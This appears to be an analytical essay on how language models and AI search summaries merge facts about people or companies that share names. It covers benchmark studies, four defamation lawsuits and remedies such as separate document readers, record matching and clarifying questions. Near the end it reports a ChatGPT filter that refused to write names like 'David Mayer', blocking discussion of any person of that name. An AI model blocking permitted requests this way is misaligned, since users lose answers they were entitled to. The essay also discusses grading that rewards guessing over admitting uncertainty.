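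In *GPTKB 2.0* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026), a language model with web search, acting as judge, rated 92.8 per cent of triples true when it saw the subject's description. Without the description, it rated 80 per cent of the same triples true, and the share it rated false rose from 0.5 to 7.7 per cent. One likely reason is that the judge sometimes looked up another entity with the same label and found that the fact didn't fit. But the description comes from the model under test, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that it might bias the judge towards agreement.

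None of these figures comes from requests that gave only a name, but they would be hard to explain if the model stored all the facts for a name together, without distinguishing between namesakes. Adding a description of a few words is often enough to get a largely accurate list.

### What happens when the name is the only key

In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) used GPT-5-mini to write about a million encyclopedia articles from recall. Their program collects the names that each article links to and requests an article on each of those. It identifies repeated subjects by name, ignoring differences in capitalisation and punctuation. If one article mentions Dresden in Germany and a later one mentions an American town also written simply as "Dresden", the program treats the town as a repeat and never requests an article on it.

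A later stage looks for different names that refer to the same thing, such as "Oxford University" and "University of Oxford". It compares the vectors for two names and, if they are similar enough, asks the model whether to combine them. This stage merged 1,814 names into the University of Oxford. In a smaller run with DeepSeek-V3, the largest total was 198, for the University of Illinois at Urbana–Champaign. Saeed and Razniewski inspected a sample of the merges and judged nearly all of them correct, with under 2 per cent debatable. One debatable merge, in the DeepSeek run, combined the bare name "Charlestown", which several other places share, with the entry for Charlestown, Massachusetts.

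These heavily absorbing entities show how a program can merge names, but they are little evidence of what the model stores, because the merging happens outside its weights. The risk is still relevant, since a bare name tends to be matched to the best-known candidate, and then nobody checks the others.

The same project's accuracy figures don't rule out articles that mix facts about different people. Checked against Wikipedia, 68.4 per cent of GPT-5-mini's claims were true, 1.2 per cent were false and 30.5 per cent could not be verified. The checker counted a claim as false only if the evidence contradicted it. If an article on a little-known chemist credited her with a namesake's prize, her Wikipedia page would probably not mention the prize, so the claim would count as unverifiable. Many of the unverifiable claims could therefore be mix-ups of this kind, even though few claims were marked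 false.

### Recognition with a name and a context

A description can only help if the model has stored something about the person it describes. Li and Shi (2026), in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, tested this with a score called NameRank. They asked 36 models about 4,685 people, tools, papers and other entities, giving a name and a short context, such as "Wei Zhang, who is a professor of mathematics at MIT working on PDEs". The models could answer "unknown". A judge model decided whether each reply contained at least one specific true fact that wasn't guessable and didn't follow from the context. NameRank is the share of models that passed. Biographies of the wrong person score zero.

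Nobel laureates in physics had an average score of 0.98, and widely used machine-learning methods 0.92. Working researchers with moderate citation counts averaged 0.40, and gold medallists at the International Mathematical Olympiad 0.12. Invented people scored about 0.02 or less, so fluent guessing added almost nothing to a score. For most of the medallists, then, most models produced no specific knowledge even when the name came with the right context.

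Many models wrote something anyway. Among replies that weren't refusals, 84,518 showed recognition and 43,831 did not, so about a third contained nothing specific and true about the person or thing. Some only reworded the context. Others were confident inventions, and Li and Shi note that the most extreme ones concerned little-known researchers with common names. In such cases, one would expect the familiar name to prompt an answer even though the model doesn't know the person. Li and Shi don't say how many of those biographies contained a namesake's facts and how many were invented outright, but they have released the replies, which would allow a count.

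Common names may also make people harder for models to recognise. In an earlier benchmark by Li, models recognised researchers with common East Asian surnames about half as often. This could be because facts about many people are attached to one name, or because there is less English-language text about each researcher.

Li and Shi also tested whether more specific context helps by adding, for 11 people, the name of something the person had made, such as Tianshou, a software library by Jiayi Weng. The average change in recognition was −0.01, and they conclude that a prompt can't create recognition that training didn't produce. That conclusion is reasonable, but several of the 11 already scored close to 1 and had little room to improve. Recognition of Weng rose by 0.11, or four more models out of 36, so the extra detail may have helped a few models retrieve stored information when the name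 alone wasn't enough.

Recall also depends on which name a request starts from. Every reply about Aman Sanger that wasn't a refusal mentioned Cursor, the coding tool he co-founded, but none of the replies about Cursor mentioned him. Of the models, 78 per cent recognised Weng's project Tianshou and 22 per cent recognised Weng. A model may link what it knows about a person mainly to the name of his work, so a request that starts from his own name can fail to retrieve it. If he shares his name with somebody better documented, the name is more strongly linked to facts about the other person.

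Li and Shi asked GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro which of two entities they knew more about. Each model's answers followed how widely the whole panel recognised a name much more closely than how well the model itself had done, which suggests that the models rely on a sense of fame instead of checking their own knowledge. But when a model had earlier failed to recognise the more famous name, it claimed to know that name better in at most 9 per cent of cases, and more often said that it knew neither. In 684 comparisons between a known entity and an invented one, a model preferred the invented one once. These pairs all came with a context, and none set an obscure person against a famous namesake, so the study didn't test cases like the accountant called Michael Jordan. Li and Shi state that a coding agent ran the experiments and wrote the paper under their direction, so the study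 also needs independent repetition.

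## Mergers documented in AI search summaries

Microsoft's Bing merged Jeffery Battle, an American aerospace educator, with a notorious namesake. Li and Shi did not test this pairing of an obscure person with a notorious one. Battle's lawsuit is one of four that bear on conflation in everyday products. The other three concern AI Overviews, the summaries Google places above its search results. An outside observer reproduced the Battle merger and a court has provisionally accepted the one in the Munich case, but the other two cases rest largely on the plaintiffs' allegations.

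| Case | Whose facts went to whom | What connects the two | Latest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battle v. Microsoft, Maryland | A convicted man's sentence to an aerospace educator | Almost identical names | Court sent it to arbitration, October 2024 |
| Two publishers v. Google, Munich | Complaints about another company to the publishers | Similar trading names, perhaps | Injunction, May 2026; Google plans to appeal |
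| MacIsaac v. Google, Ontario | Sexual and violent offences to a fiddler; second man not established | Not established | MacIsaac dropped the suit, July 2026 |
| Keene v. Google, Illinois | Probably another prisoner's life sentence to an author | The same true-crime story | Amended complaint, October 2026 |

### Two men named Battle

Jeffery Battle is an Air Force veteran and businessman who has taught as an adjunct professor. Jeffrey Leon Battle was one of the Portland Seven. Knowing Machines, a research project on how AI systems are trained, describes the group as US citizens who tried to join the Taliban after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The two men's first names differ only in the order of two letters.

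The best evidence of the merger comes from the law professor Eugene Volokh, who ran the search himself when Battle sued in 2023. He published the result in *New Lawsuit Against Bing Based on Allegedly AI-Hallucinated Libelous Statements*, a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors. Bing's paragraph covered the educator's career and then continued "However, Battle was sentenced …". Volokh knew of no other website that connected the two men.

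"However" contrasts a respectable career with a prison sentence, which makes sense only if both belong to one man. Using the surname alone omits the spelling of the first name and the middle name Leon, the only parts of the name that could have shown a careful reader that the paragraph was now about a second person. Llama2-7b's "and again" also falsely linked the two Senators Grundy, but it made one man's career look odd, while "However" presents an educator as a convict.

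A libel is, roughly, a false written statement that damages somebody's reputation, but true statements can also be libelous if their arrangement implies something false and damaging. Lawyers call this libel by juxtaposition, or by implication. If a newspaper prints "Smith left the bank in March" and then "In April, auditors found a million dollars missing", many readers will conclude that Smith took the money, although neither sentence contains that accusation. In a merged biography, the false implication is that two people are the same person.

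This matters in American law because, under Section 230, an online service doesn't count as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. Microsoft might have argued that Bing only passed on accurate material from other sites. Volokh doubts that this would have worked, and gives the hypothetical example of a blogger who quotes one site about Joe Schmoe the professor and another about Joe Schmoe the criminal. The blogger is generally protected for both quotations. If he combines them so that the two Schmoes seem to be the same man, the libel comes from what he added, and he probably loses the protection. Courts have also denied protection to services that contribute materially to what makes the content unlawful.

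On this argument, the case depends mainly on the linking words. An ordinary page of search results would have listed both Battles in separate entries without libelling anyone. A summary that listed the two men's facts under one heading would be a harder case, because the heading would arguably have the same effect as "However", but the search company would have added less wording of its own.

Volokh also saw obstacles. Battle represented himself, and his complaint had flaws. He would probably have had to prove at least negligence, and perhaps that Microsoft knew the statement was false or was reckless about it. His allegation that Microsoft didn't promptly fix the error after he reported it was therefore important. He wanted money and the permanent removal of the false information. In October 2024 the court sent the dispute to private arbitration. The evidence that Bing merged the two men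 is strong, but the court never decided whether Microsoft was liable.

### Two publishers and another company's complaints

The Munich case is about organizations. One plaintiff is a publishing house with twelve imprints, which sells its titles through an online shop called Verlagshaus24. The other is its subsidiary, which publishes books and magazines on technology and history under the name GeraMond. In January 2026, searches for "Verlagshaus24" together with "Betrugsmasche", German for "scam", produced two AI Overviews, both beginning with "Yes". Munich Regional Court I (2026) records as undisputed that Google's autocomplete suggests "Betrugsmasche" to people who type the shop's name.

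The official German text of the judgment, LG München I (2026), reproduces both overviews. The first, from 20 January, describes Verlagshaus24 as known for dubious business practices and connects it with subscription traps, naming two other companies in brackets, Medienverlag 24 and SEO Dienstleistungs-GmbH. It also misspells GeraMond as "GeraMont". The second, from 26 January, gives Verlagshaus24 the alias "Medienverlag24" and reports unexpected bills for "Premium Gold" packages after telephone calls that many customers can't remember.

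Calling one entity an alias of another is about as explicit as a merger can be. The two names are similar, since "Verlagshaus" means publishing house, "Medienverlag" means media publisher, and both names end in 24. The court made no finding on whether this resemblance caused the merger. It can't be the whole explanation, because the overviews also tied the shop to a company with a quite different name.

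Both overviews relied on a law firm's article, listed as their first source, which warned readers about another business and didn't mention the publishers. The court concluded that the claim about telephone calls and unexpected bills clearly came from this article. Other claims, such as that the shop fails to unlock digital content that customers have paid for, may have come from online reviews of the publishers. Google submitted reviews that complained of undelivered subscriptions and poor customer service. The overviews therefore seem to have combined complaints about the publishers with complaints about another business, as the Hanley paragraph combined a birth and a death.

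The publishers asked for a preliminary injunction, a quick and provisional order for which they only had to make their case credible. They submitted a sworn statement that they had no connection with the other companies. Google replied that it had no knowledge either way, and the court treated the connection as untrue for the purposes of the proceeding. Google had to prove the claims about customer service, because German law requires whoever makes a damaging factual claim to prove it. It couldn't, so the court banned those claims too, without establishing that they were false. The banned statements therefore include some that were not facts about another company. The court did not need to decide whether the complaints about the other company were justified.

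### A claim that none of the cited pages makes

Google argued that an AI Overview displays other people's information, as a list of links does. German courts have treated search engines as indirect contributors to harm, liable only after someone notifies them of an obvious violation. The court instead held Google directly liable.

The first reason was that the overviews answered the question in their own words and order, with an introduction, a list of typical tricks and advice for victims. The court gave more weight to the second reason, that the overviews contained statements found in none of the linked pages. None of those pages connected the publishers with the other companies or claimed that they often switched between those names. The court reasoned that if Google had shown only search results, the law firm's article would hardly have appeared as the leading evidence about a shop it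 never mentions.

The court then considered what a victim could do if the law treated the overview as someone else's words. The publishers couldn't sue the law firm, because it had written nothing about them. If Google had to act only on obvious violations, the publishers would have had no adequate remedy against a falsehood that takes some investigation to uncover. This argument fits mergers particularly well. When a website publishes an invented claim, the victim can at least pursue the site, but when a summary moves an accurate statement from one subject to another, the original author has done nothing wrong.

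Google also said that users could check the links themselves. A click would have exposed the problem, since the article doesn't mention the shop. But the court held that a reader has no reason to click when the answer is complete and carries no warning. It applied a rule from press law, under which a publisher is liable for a self-contained headline even if the article corrects it.

According to the court, Google could have checked the overview against the pages listed beneath it, but failed to do so even after the publishers complained. This check would probably have caught the merger, because the cited article names a different company. It might miss a merger like Battle's unless it also checked every sentence against the same man's page, as D-FActScore does.

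The court had more difficulty with the statement that Verlagshaus24 "is known for" dubious practices, which it classified as an opinion. German law protects even unfounded opinions, but it gives them less protection when they rest on an untrue fact. Here the untrue fact was the link to the other companies, about which someone might legitimately have held a low opinion. The court also noted that an algorithm had produced the opinion, so it expressed nobody's conviction.

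The judgment also sets a limit that resembles the American doctrine. The publishers asked the court to ban the statement that they sell subscriptions and collect payments in a disreputable way. The court refused because it found no such statement in either overview, and because an implied claim is unlawful only if it is factual and readers can't avoid inferring it. Battle's paragraph would surely meet that test, since "However, Battle" allows only one reading. The court's finding is puzzling, though, because the first overview, as the German judgment reproduces it, ends by warning of a known scheme that sells subscriptions in a disreputable way and collects debts, which is very close to the statement the court said it could not find. The court also declined to ban a claim that the publishers worked with a debt collection agency, because it considered the claim too mild to shift the burden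 of proof to Google and the publishers hadn't shown it to be untrue.

Google could be fined up to €250,000 for each breach of the injunction. In June 2026 it said that the case concerned "specific and narrow errors" and that it would appeal, according to Foo (2026) in Reuters, *Google on the hook for what its AI tells users, court rules*. An appeal court may well disagree with the Munich judges, because other German courts have ruled differently. Early in June a Berlin court decided, in a different context, that an AI Overview is just another form of search result and leaves Google with limited liability, according to The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable*. In September 2025 a Frankfurt court accepted that a false overview could be unlawful but dismissed the claim because the overview was not false, according to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews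 on three grounds in Munich*.

Vetrugno, in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks*, sees the German courts as converging on holding the system's operator responsible. His examples include a Hamburg ruling on a chatbot and a Hamm ruling under unfair-competition law, which can now be appealed to the Federal Court of Justice. "Converging" seems too strong, because the Berlin decision points the other way. The Hamm appeal may settle part of the question, but it won't necessarily address cases where a system attributes one company's facts to another.

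### A fiddler and offences that weren't his

In December 2025 the Sipekne'katik First Nation cancelled a concert by Ashley MacIsaac, a fiddler from Cape Breton, Nova Scotia, after complaints from the public that cited an AI Overview. In a statement of claim filed in Ontario in February 2026, he alleged that the overview described him as convicted of sexual assault, luring a child over the internet and assault causing bodily harm, and as listed on the national sex offender registry. He asked for C$1.5 million.

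The First Nation apologised, and mxdwn's *Ashley MacIsaac Files Lawsuit Against Google For AI Overview Inaccuracy* (2026) quotes the First Nation's explanation that an AI-assisted search had "mistakenly associated you with offences unrelated to you". That wording suggests that somebody else committed real offences, but it doesn't identify anyone. Search Engine Journal's *Google Sued For AI Overview Misinformation* describes the claim in some detail but doesn't identify anyone either. A namesake would be an obvious explanation, since MacIsaac is a common surname in Cape Breton. But conflation requires two real entities, and on this evidence only one is certain. The overview may have invented the convictions, which would have harmed him just as much.

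Before the lawsuit, a Google spokesperson said that the overviews change frequently and that Google uses cases in which the feature misinterprets web content to improve its systems. This comment also leaves open whether the error was a merger, because the feature could have misinterpreted a page about another man, which would be a merger, or a page about MacIsaac himself.

No court will now examine the point in this lawsuit, because MacIsaac filed a notice of discontinuance on 29 July 2026, according to Powless (2026), in *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit*. Google had not filed a defence when the claim became public, so the court record did not then include its account of where the convictions came from. It seems best to treat the case as a suspected merger and give it little weight as evidence of how mergers arise.

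### An author and the man he informed on

James Keene's case involves two men with different names. The Apple TV series *Black Bird* dramatises how Keene, while serving a ten-year drug sentence, agreed to befriend fellow prisoner Larry Hall and draw out a confession for the FBI. Hall, a suspected serial killer, was serving life for kidnapping. Articles about the series mention both men, often in the same sentence.

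Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), a post on a blog that follows AI litigation, quotes the complaint that Keene filed on 14 October 2026. The complaint alleges that in May 2025 Google described him as serving life without parole for multiple convictions and cited a Wikipedia article that did not say this. Google later allegedly said he was serving life for the murders of three women. On 15 June 2026, an AI Overview allegedly added a location, Butner, North Carolina.

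The life sentence fits Hall but not Keene, so a merger of the two men is the most likely explanation. This is an inference, because the passages quoted from the complaint don't name Hall. Hall was convicted of kidnapping, so a life sentence for three murders is true of neither man. If Google did write that, it may have attached Hall's sentence to Keene and invented the murder convictions to match Hall's reputation.

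The other statements in the complaint look more like exaggerations of Keene's own past than mergers with another person. Overviews from the summer and autumn of 2026 allegedly called him a "successful drug/gun dealer" and a "former drug-dealing kingpin". The complaint says that he never sold guns and was never a kingpin. One of the overviews, from 28 September, apparently gave the correct ten-year sentence but added weapons to the drug offence.

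In September 2026 a federal judge in Illinois, Thomas Durkin, let part of the case proceed. Google had pointed to a disclaimer that its AI may make mistakes, but the judge found that the parties disputed whether the disclaimer had appeared. He treated Keene as a limited public figure, someone prominent in connection with a particular subject. Keene must therefore prove actual malice, meaning that Google knew the statements were false or recklessly disregarded whether they were. This is difficult to prove in a merger because no employee chose to accuse him of anything.

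Keene relies instead on what Google knew after he complained. He says that he wrote twice in May 2025 and again after 27 June, and that Google privately apologised for an "unknown error". If the statement about Butner appeared as he alleges, the claim about a life sentence returned more than a year after his first complaint. Google had told the Munich judges that the disputed texts in their case no longer appeared, but they replied that nobody could rule out the texts' return. None of Keene's allegations has been proven, and Google had not yet responded to the new complaint.

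### Why lawsuits can't give a rate

These cases show that conflation has occurred in deployed search products, through a near-identical name and probably through a shared story, but they don't show how often it occurs. An error reaches court only if somebody notices it, is harmed enough to sue and has the time. A summary that gives a chemist her namesake's doctorate is unlikely to lead to a lawsuit, and the chemist may never see it. All four lawsuits concern false accusations of crimes or business misconduct, which reflects what people sue over, so they are weak evidence of which facts systems most often attribute to the wrong person.

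The number of summaries that did not merge anyone is also missing. Even for a single search, a screenshot shows only that the text appeared once. Volokh said only that Bing produced the merged paragraph "at least sometimes". The two Munich overviews appeared six days apart and differed considerably. Later searches with the same words produced an overview that warned against confusing the publishers' shop with a dubious business mentioned in similar contexts. The system could evidently distinguish the two sometimes, but the case file can't show how often.

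Accuracy surveys don't show how often AI summaries merge different people. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) cites an analysis by the AI company Oumi for the *New York Times*, in which overviews based on Google's Gemini 3 model answered 91 per cent of questions correctly. The remaining 9 per cent could be errors of any kind, and the questions may have included few shared names, so the figure isn't even an upper limit on the rate of mergers in summaries about people. Oumi also found that the linked sources didn't support 56 per cent of the correct answers. A claim's absence from the cited pages is therefore weak evidence of a merger on its own, although it was central to the publishers' case.

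The court records also contain little about what caused the errors, because judges can decide whether a statement is false and who is responsible for it without knowing why the system wrote it. In the Munich case, the links beside the overview are a good clue, but a program may also have given the model other pages, or the model may have relied on its training. The companies could determine the cause from their logs.

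## Ways of keeping namesakes apart

A company whose logs showed where a model had conflated two entities would still have to choose a remedy. The least demanding is to change the prompt, the text that tells a model what to do, because this requires no retraining and little extra computation.

### Worked examples in the prompt

Lee and colleagues placed two worked examples before each AmbigDocs question. One asks where the Griswold House is and supplies two passages, one about a house in Guilford, Connecticut, and one about a house in Newport, Rhode Island. The sample answer, about 50 words long, begins by stating that there are two Griswold Houses, then gives the fuller name and location of each.

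| Model | Complete replies with examples (%) | Change in points | Merged replies with examples (%) | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7b | 20.3 | −6.6 | 21.7 | +0.7 |
| Mistral-7b | 43.5 | +10.7 | 18.9 | 0.0 |
| Llama2-13b | 21.5 | +8.6 | 22.7 | −0.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 10.1 | +3.1 | 18.6 | −1.6 |
| GPT-4 | 58.6 | +19.7 | 12.8 | −8.2 |

GPT-4 improved most and was the only model that merged namesakes much less often. Its rate of merging fell by 8 points, more than chance would readily produce in 500 questions. Mistral-7b gave complete replies more often, mainly in place of partial ones. The examples led it to mention more of the namesakes, but it mixed them up as often as before.

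Chiang and Lee found no consistent benefit from including examples with ambiguous names in the prompt. They compared a prompt containing two sample biographies of people who share their names with others to one containing two sample biographies of people with unambiguous names. Over the 500 names in AmbigBio, the ambiguous examples raised the automatic D-FActScore of ChatGPT and the two Llama models by 0.8 to 2.8 points, but lowered Tulu's by 1.7 and Vicuna's by 1.2.

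The most likely reason is the content of the sample answers. In Chiang and Lee's ambiguous examples, the passages covered several people with the same name, but the biography covered only one. A model that copied this pattern would write about one person and leave out the rest. Unlike the Griswold example, these examples contain no text that keeps two people apart.

Chiang and Lee's comparison prompt included examples, whereas Lee and colleagues' had none, so some of GPT-4's gain may come from seeing any example of the expected format. Chiang and Lee also did not test GPT-4. Testing both kinds of example on the same models would show how much the sample answer matters.

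### One reader for each document

MADAM-RAG, the method that Wang and colleagues proposed in 2025, prevents a single copy of the model from reading about several namesakes at once. In their main example, the question is when Michael Jordan was born. One document gives 1963 for the basketball player, and another gives 1956 for a professor of machine learning. A third falsely gives 1998 for the basketball player, and a fourth gives no birth year.

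1. The program gives each document to a separate copy of the model, which Wang and colleagues call an agent. Each agent writes an answer and an explanation from that document alone.
2. Another copy, the aggregator, reads the agents' replies and writes a list of all the correct answers, with reasons. In this case it should keep 1963 and 1956, because they belong to different men, and discard 1998.
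3. Each agent answers again, this time with the aggregator's list and reasons as well as its own document. It can keep its answer or change it.
4. The program stops when no agent changes its answer, or after three rounds, and returns the aggregator's latest list.

An agent that reads only about the professor cannot take a wrong date from the basketball player's page. MADAM-RAG also protects people with little documentation. In a test of 200 questions with two correct answers each, one answer had a single supporting document and the other had between one and three. As the imbalance grew, scores fell by up to 8 per cent with an ordinary prompt containing all the documents, and by less with MADAM-RAG.

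Wang and colleagues also built RAMDocs, a set of 500 questions adapted from AmbigDocs. Each question has one to three correct answers, and up to two of its documents contain a planted false answer and up to two are irrelevant. The table gives the percentage of questions for which a model listed every correct answer and no planted one.

| Model | AmbigDocs, ordinary prompt | AmbigDocs, MADAM-RAG | RAMDocs, ordinary prompt | RAMDocs, MADAM-RAG |
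|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 54.2 | 58.2 | 32.6 | 34.4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 41.2 | 52.7 | 20.6 | 26.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 51.5 | 63.0 | 25.0 | 28.0 |

MADAM-RAG did better in every comparison, but its best RAMDocs score was only 34.4 per cent, which is nine more correct answers out of 500 than the ordinary prompt gave with the same model. Wang and colleagues report in their abstract a gain of up to 11.4 points on AmbigDocs, but this is over Astute RAG, an earlier method that did worse there than the ordinary prompt with all three models. The ordinary prompt already included the Michael Jordan case as a worked example, so the gains in the table are in addition to any benefit from that example.

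With Llama 3.3 on RAMDocs, the aggregator helped more than further rounds of debate. Adding it in the first round raised F1, which combines the share of given answers that are correct with the share of correct answers that are given, from 59.8 to 68.6. Two further rounds without an aggregator added only 3.6 points. Further rounds helped much more on FaithEval, a test in which the documents conflict but only one answer is right. For namesakes, a single round with an aggregator may therefore provide most of the benefit.

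These scores don't check which person each birth year belongs to, so an aggregator that gave the professor's year to the basketball player would still get full marks. We therefore don't know whether MADAM-RAG reduces merging.

Later work also raises doubts about how well the approach carries over to ordinary text. *X-MADAM-RAG* (2026) adapts it to documents in Chinese and English. The adapted method beat single prompts on the original test, but a rule-based program with no language model got a perfect score, so the documents must have followed a very regular pattern. On more natural-sounding documents, the method did worse than single prompts because the step that extracts an answer from each document was unreliable.

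Another option is to remove passages that conflict. *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (2026) tested this on RAMDocs with newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. When a model judged all the passages at once, it tended to discard too much evidence, and locating the conflicts step by step preserved more. Removing passages is risky for namesakes because the birth years 1956 and 1963 conflict only if there is one Michael Jordan. A program that doesn't check this could delete the passages about the professor.

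### Deciding who is who before writing

Databases have long handled that check with entity matching, which compares two records to determine whether they describe the same entity. Banks depend on it because they must check their customers against sanctions lists, and a false match can implicate an innocent namesake.

In *OpenSanctions Pairs*, Smith, Sesodia and colleagues (2026) tested language models on samples of at most 10,000 pairs of records, drawn from a collection of 755,540 pairs from 293 sources. OpenSanctions, which combines sanctions lists and other public registers, had already labelled whether each pair referred to the same entity. One pair is two men called Khalid Mehmood, both on Pakistan's list of proscribed persons. Their identity numbers and fathers' names differ, but OpenSanctions' rule-based program gave the pair a match score of 0.98 out of 1.

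Smith and colleagues told the models to look for contradictions, such as different dates or identity numbers, rather than similarities. A missing detail did not count as a difference, and a model had to answer that the records matched unless it found a contradiction. The table shows results without worked examples. The two error rates are calculated from the outcome shares they report.

| Method | Different entities wrongly matched (%) | Same entity wrongly kept apart (%) | F1 |
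|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSanctions' rules | 62 | 1 | 91.3 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 29 | 1 | 95.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 13 | 1 | 97.8 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 6 | 1 | 98.5 |
| GPT-4o | 4 | 1 | 99.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 | 8 | 95.5 |

F1 is a poor guide to how a method treats namesakes, because 77 per cent of the pairs are true matches and a program that always answered "same" would score 87. GPT-5 Nano and Claude Opus 4.5 have almost the same F1, but GPT-5 Nano wrongly joined different entities about eleven times as often. A third of all the pairs are matches that follow automatically from other matches, and no analyst judged them separately. They inflate every F1 and probably make the rates of wrongly separated records look too low. They don't affect the first column, because an analyst judged every pair of different entities.

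Four of the five models in the table made more wrong matches than wrong separations. According to Smith and colleagues, the wrong separations typically occurred because the models missed matches between names in different scripts, such as Latin and Cyrillic, or sometimes treated a date that was off by one as a contradiction. Worked examples hardly helped, with GPT-5.2 Pro's F1 rising from 98.5 without them to 98.8 with four.

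Treating records as a match unless they conflict suits OpenSanctions, because its software has already picked out pairs that look alike. The same rule would be dangerous for biographies. A passage that gives only the swimmer's birth in 1936 does not contradict one that gives only the coach's death in 1970, so the rule would merge the two Dick Hanleys. A system that writes about people also needs an "unsure" option, like the one Hu and colleagues gave the model that links entities in GPTKB 2.0.

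Smith and colleagues tested the models only on pairs of records, not on grouping many records. In grouping, one false link between a page about the swimmer and a page about the coach may cause all their other pages to be combined. The researchers also did not have the models write anything from the matched records, so it is still unknown how much matching would reduce mergers in finished biographies.

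### Asking which person is meant, or declining to answer

A chatbot could ask whether the user means the swimmer or the football coach. The user could often answer in a word or two, which would supply the kind of description that Hu and colleagues attach to names when they request facts from GPT-5.1.

Asking the user to clarify every time would be tiresome. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) tests when models ask for clarification, and it includes a question only if it meets four conditions.

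- The ambiguity is apparent from the question, as with the names of films, temples or airports, which often recur.
- No one meaning is overwhelmingly more likely than the others.
- The candidates are real alternatives that a short label, such as a year or an occupation, can distinguish.
- The answer depends on which candidate the user chooses.

The second condition rules out asking "Which Albert Einstein?" The first excludes many cases that matter here, because a request about Dick Hanley contains no sign that there were two people with that name.

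Whether to ask also depends on how much trouble a mistake would cause. If an answer about the wrong person would cause the user ten times as much trouble as a clarifying question, asking is worthwhile once there is more than a 10 per cent chance that the user means somebody else. When the user wants to know about a criminal record, a much smaller chance would justify asking.

Models seldom ask users to clarify ambiguous questions. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that they can often recognise an ambiguous question when told to judge it, but rarely indicate the ambiguity in ordinary replies. Supplying documents made them even less likely to ask for clarification, whether or not the question was ambiguous. This is a problem for namesakes, because the documents are often the first sign that several people share a name. The paper covers many kinds of ambiguity, so its results may not apply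 equally to names.

One explanation is that common tests reward guessing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) analyses tests that give one point for a correct answer and none for anything else, including "I don't know". Suppose the answer key must give Dick Hanley's birth year as either 1936 or 1894, and a model can't tell which. One of the two guesses must have a 50% or better chance of earning the point, while "I don't know" or a clarifying question has none. The paper proves that abstaining is never the best strategy under such grading, whatever the model's beliefs about the answer key.

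*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) restates the argument and names eight widely cited tests that give no credit for expressing uncertainty, including GPQA (difficult science questions) and SWE-bench (programming tasks). It adds that training on human preferences can have a similar effect, since people often prefer confident answers to hedged ones.

How a model is rewarded affects when it should guess. If a correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong one 0 and "I don't know" 0.3, a model would do best to answer only when its chance of being right exceeded 30 per cent. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that a moderate reward for abstaining during training substantially reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. Its experiments include mathematics problems, which are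 very different from questions about people.

The incentive to guess explains why a model picks one Dick Hanley instead of asking, but it explains mergers less well. A model that combines the two men may be sure of each fact, because one of its passages states that Dick Hanley died in 1970. Rewarding "I don't know" might reduce invented details and answers about the wrong person but leave many mergers in place.

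### Blocking a name

OpenAI has also prevented ChatGPT from writing certain names at all. In late November 2024, users noticed that it could not produce "David Mayer". Cuthbertson (2024), in *ChatGPT refuses to say one specific name*, reports that it displayed the message "I'm unable to produce a response" and ended the chat. According to a press report in the public AI Incident Database, the reply to "Who is David Mayer?" would begin to appear and then vanish.

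404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reports the same failure for Jonathan Zittrain and Jonathan Turley, both law professors. The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* adds David Faber and Brian Hood, and reports that these names remained blocked after OpenAI fixed the problem with Mayer's. OpenAI said a tool had flagged Mayer's name by mistake. According to another report in the AI Incident Database, a spokesman would not comment on individual cases but said ChatGPT may withhold some information about people to protect their privacy.

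Hood's case suggests one possible motive for blocking names. Fortune (2023) reported that ChatGPT had named him, an Australian mayor, among the people found guilty in a bribery case. His lawyers said that he had reported the bribes and was never charged. If so, ChatGPT presented the whistleblower as an offender, an error similar to Google's alleged claim that James Keene had received a life sentence. OpenAI has not confirmed that it blocked Hood's name for this reason, and legal complaints evidently didn't always lead to a block. In a test described in the AI Incident Database, ChatGPT still wrote about Mark Walters, who had sued OpenAI for defamation in 2023.

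A filter of this kind matches strings of letters without identifying the person they refer to. Many users guessed that the block concerned David Mayer de Rothschild, who denied having requested it. ZME Science notes that ChatGPT would discuss "David de Rothschild" but failed when writing "David Mayer". ChatGPT could therefore still discuss the man users suspected the filter was meant to protect, but couldn't name any other David Mayer, including a historian. 404 Media found that the phrase ended the chat wherever it appeared in a user's prompt, so a user who pasted in a guest list containing the name could have triggered the filter by accident.

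Unlike the other remedies, a block stops every merged biography that contains the full name. But to let through replies about the namesakes, the filter would have to determine which Brian Hood a reply was about, and systems that merge people are unreliable at this.

### Who pays for each remedy

Answers that cover every namesake take longer to read. An answer can say where two Griswold Houses are in fifty words, but many names have more than two bearers, and a full biography of each would make the one the user wanted hard to find. A short list of the candidates, like a disambiguation page, would take less space and let the user choose.

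Reading documents separately and matching records both require computation. The table gives the maximum number of model runs needed to answer one request, assuming MADAM-RAG uses all three rounds and matching compares every pair of documents before a single model writes the answer.

| Documents | Ordinary prompt | MADAM-RAG | Matching every pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 18 | 11 |
| 10 | 1 | 33 | 46 |
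| 20 | 1 | 63 | 191 |

Matching is cheaper for five documents and about three times as expensive for twenty. Ruling out obviously different records first, as OpenSanctions' software does, would reduce the number of comparisons. In Smith and colleagues' tests, the DeepSeek model took about 70 seconds per pair and a smaller Llama model about 25, so a search engine that has to answer immediately would have to use much faster models or match records in advance.

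Clarifying questions add a step for the user, and some users can't answer them. The great-nephew in the Marlow example could explain that his great-aunt was a schoolteacher, but an employer who has only a name from an application might not know which of two people it belongs to. A summary at the top of search results usually has to appear before the user can answer a question.

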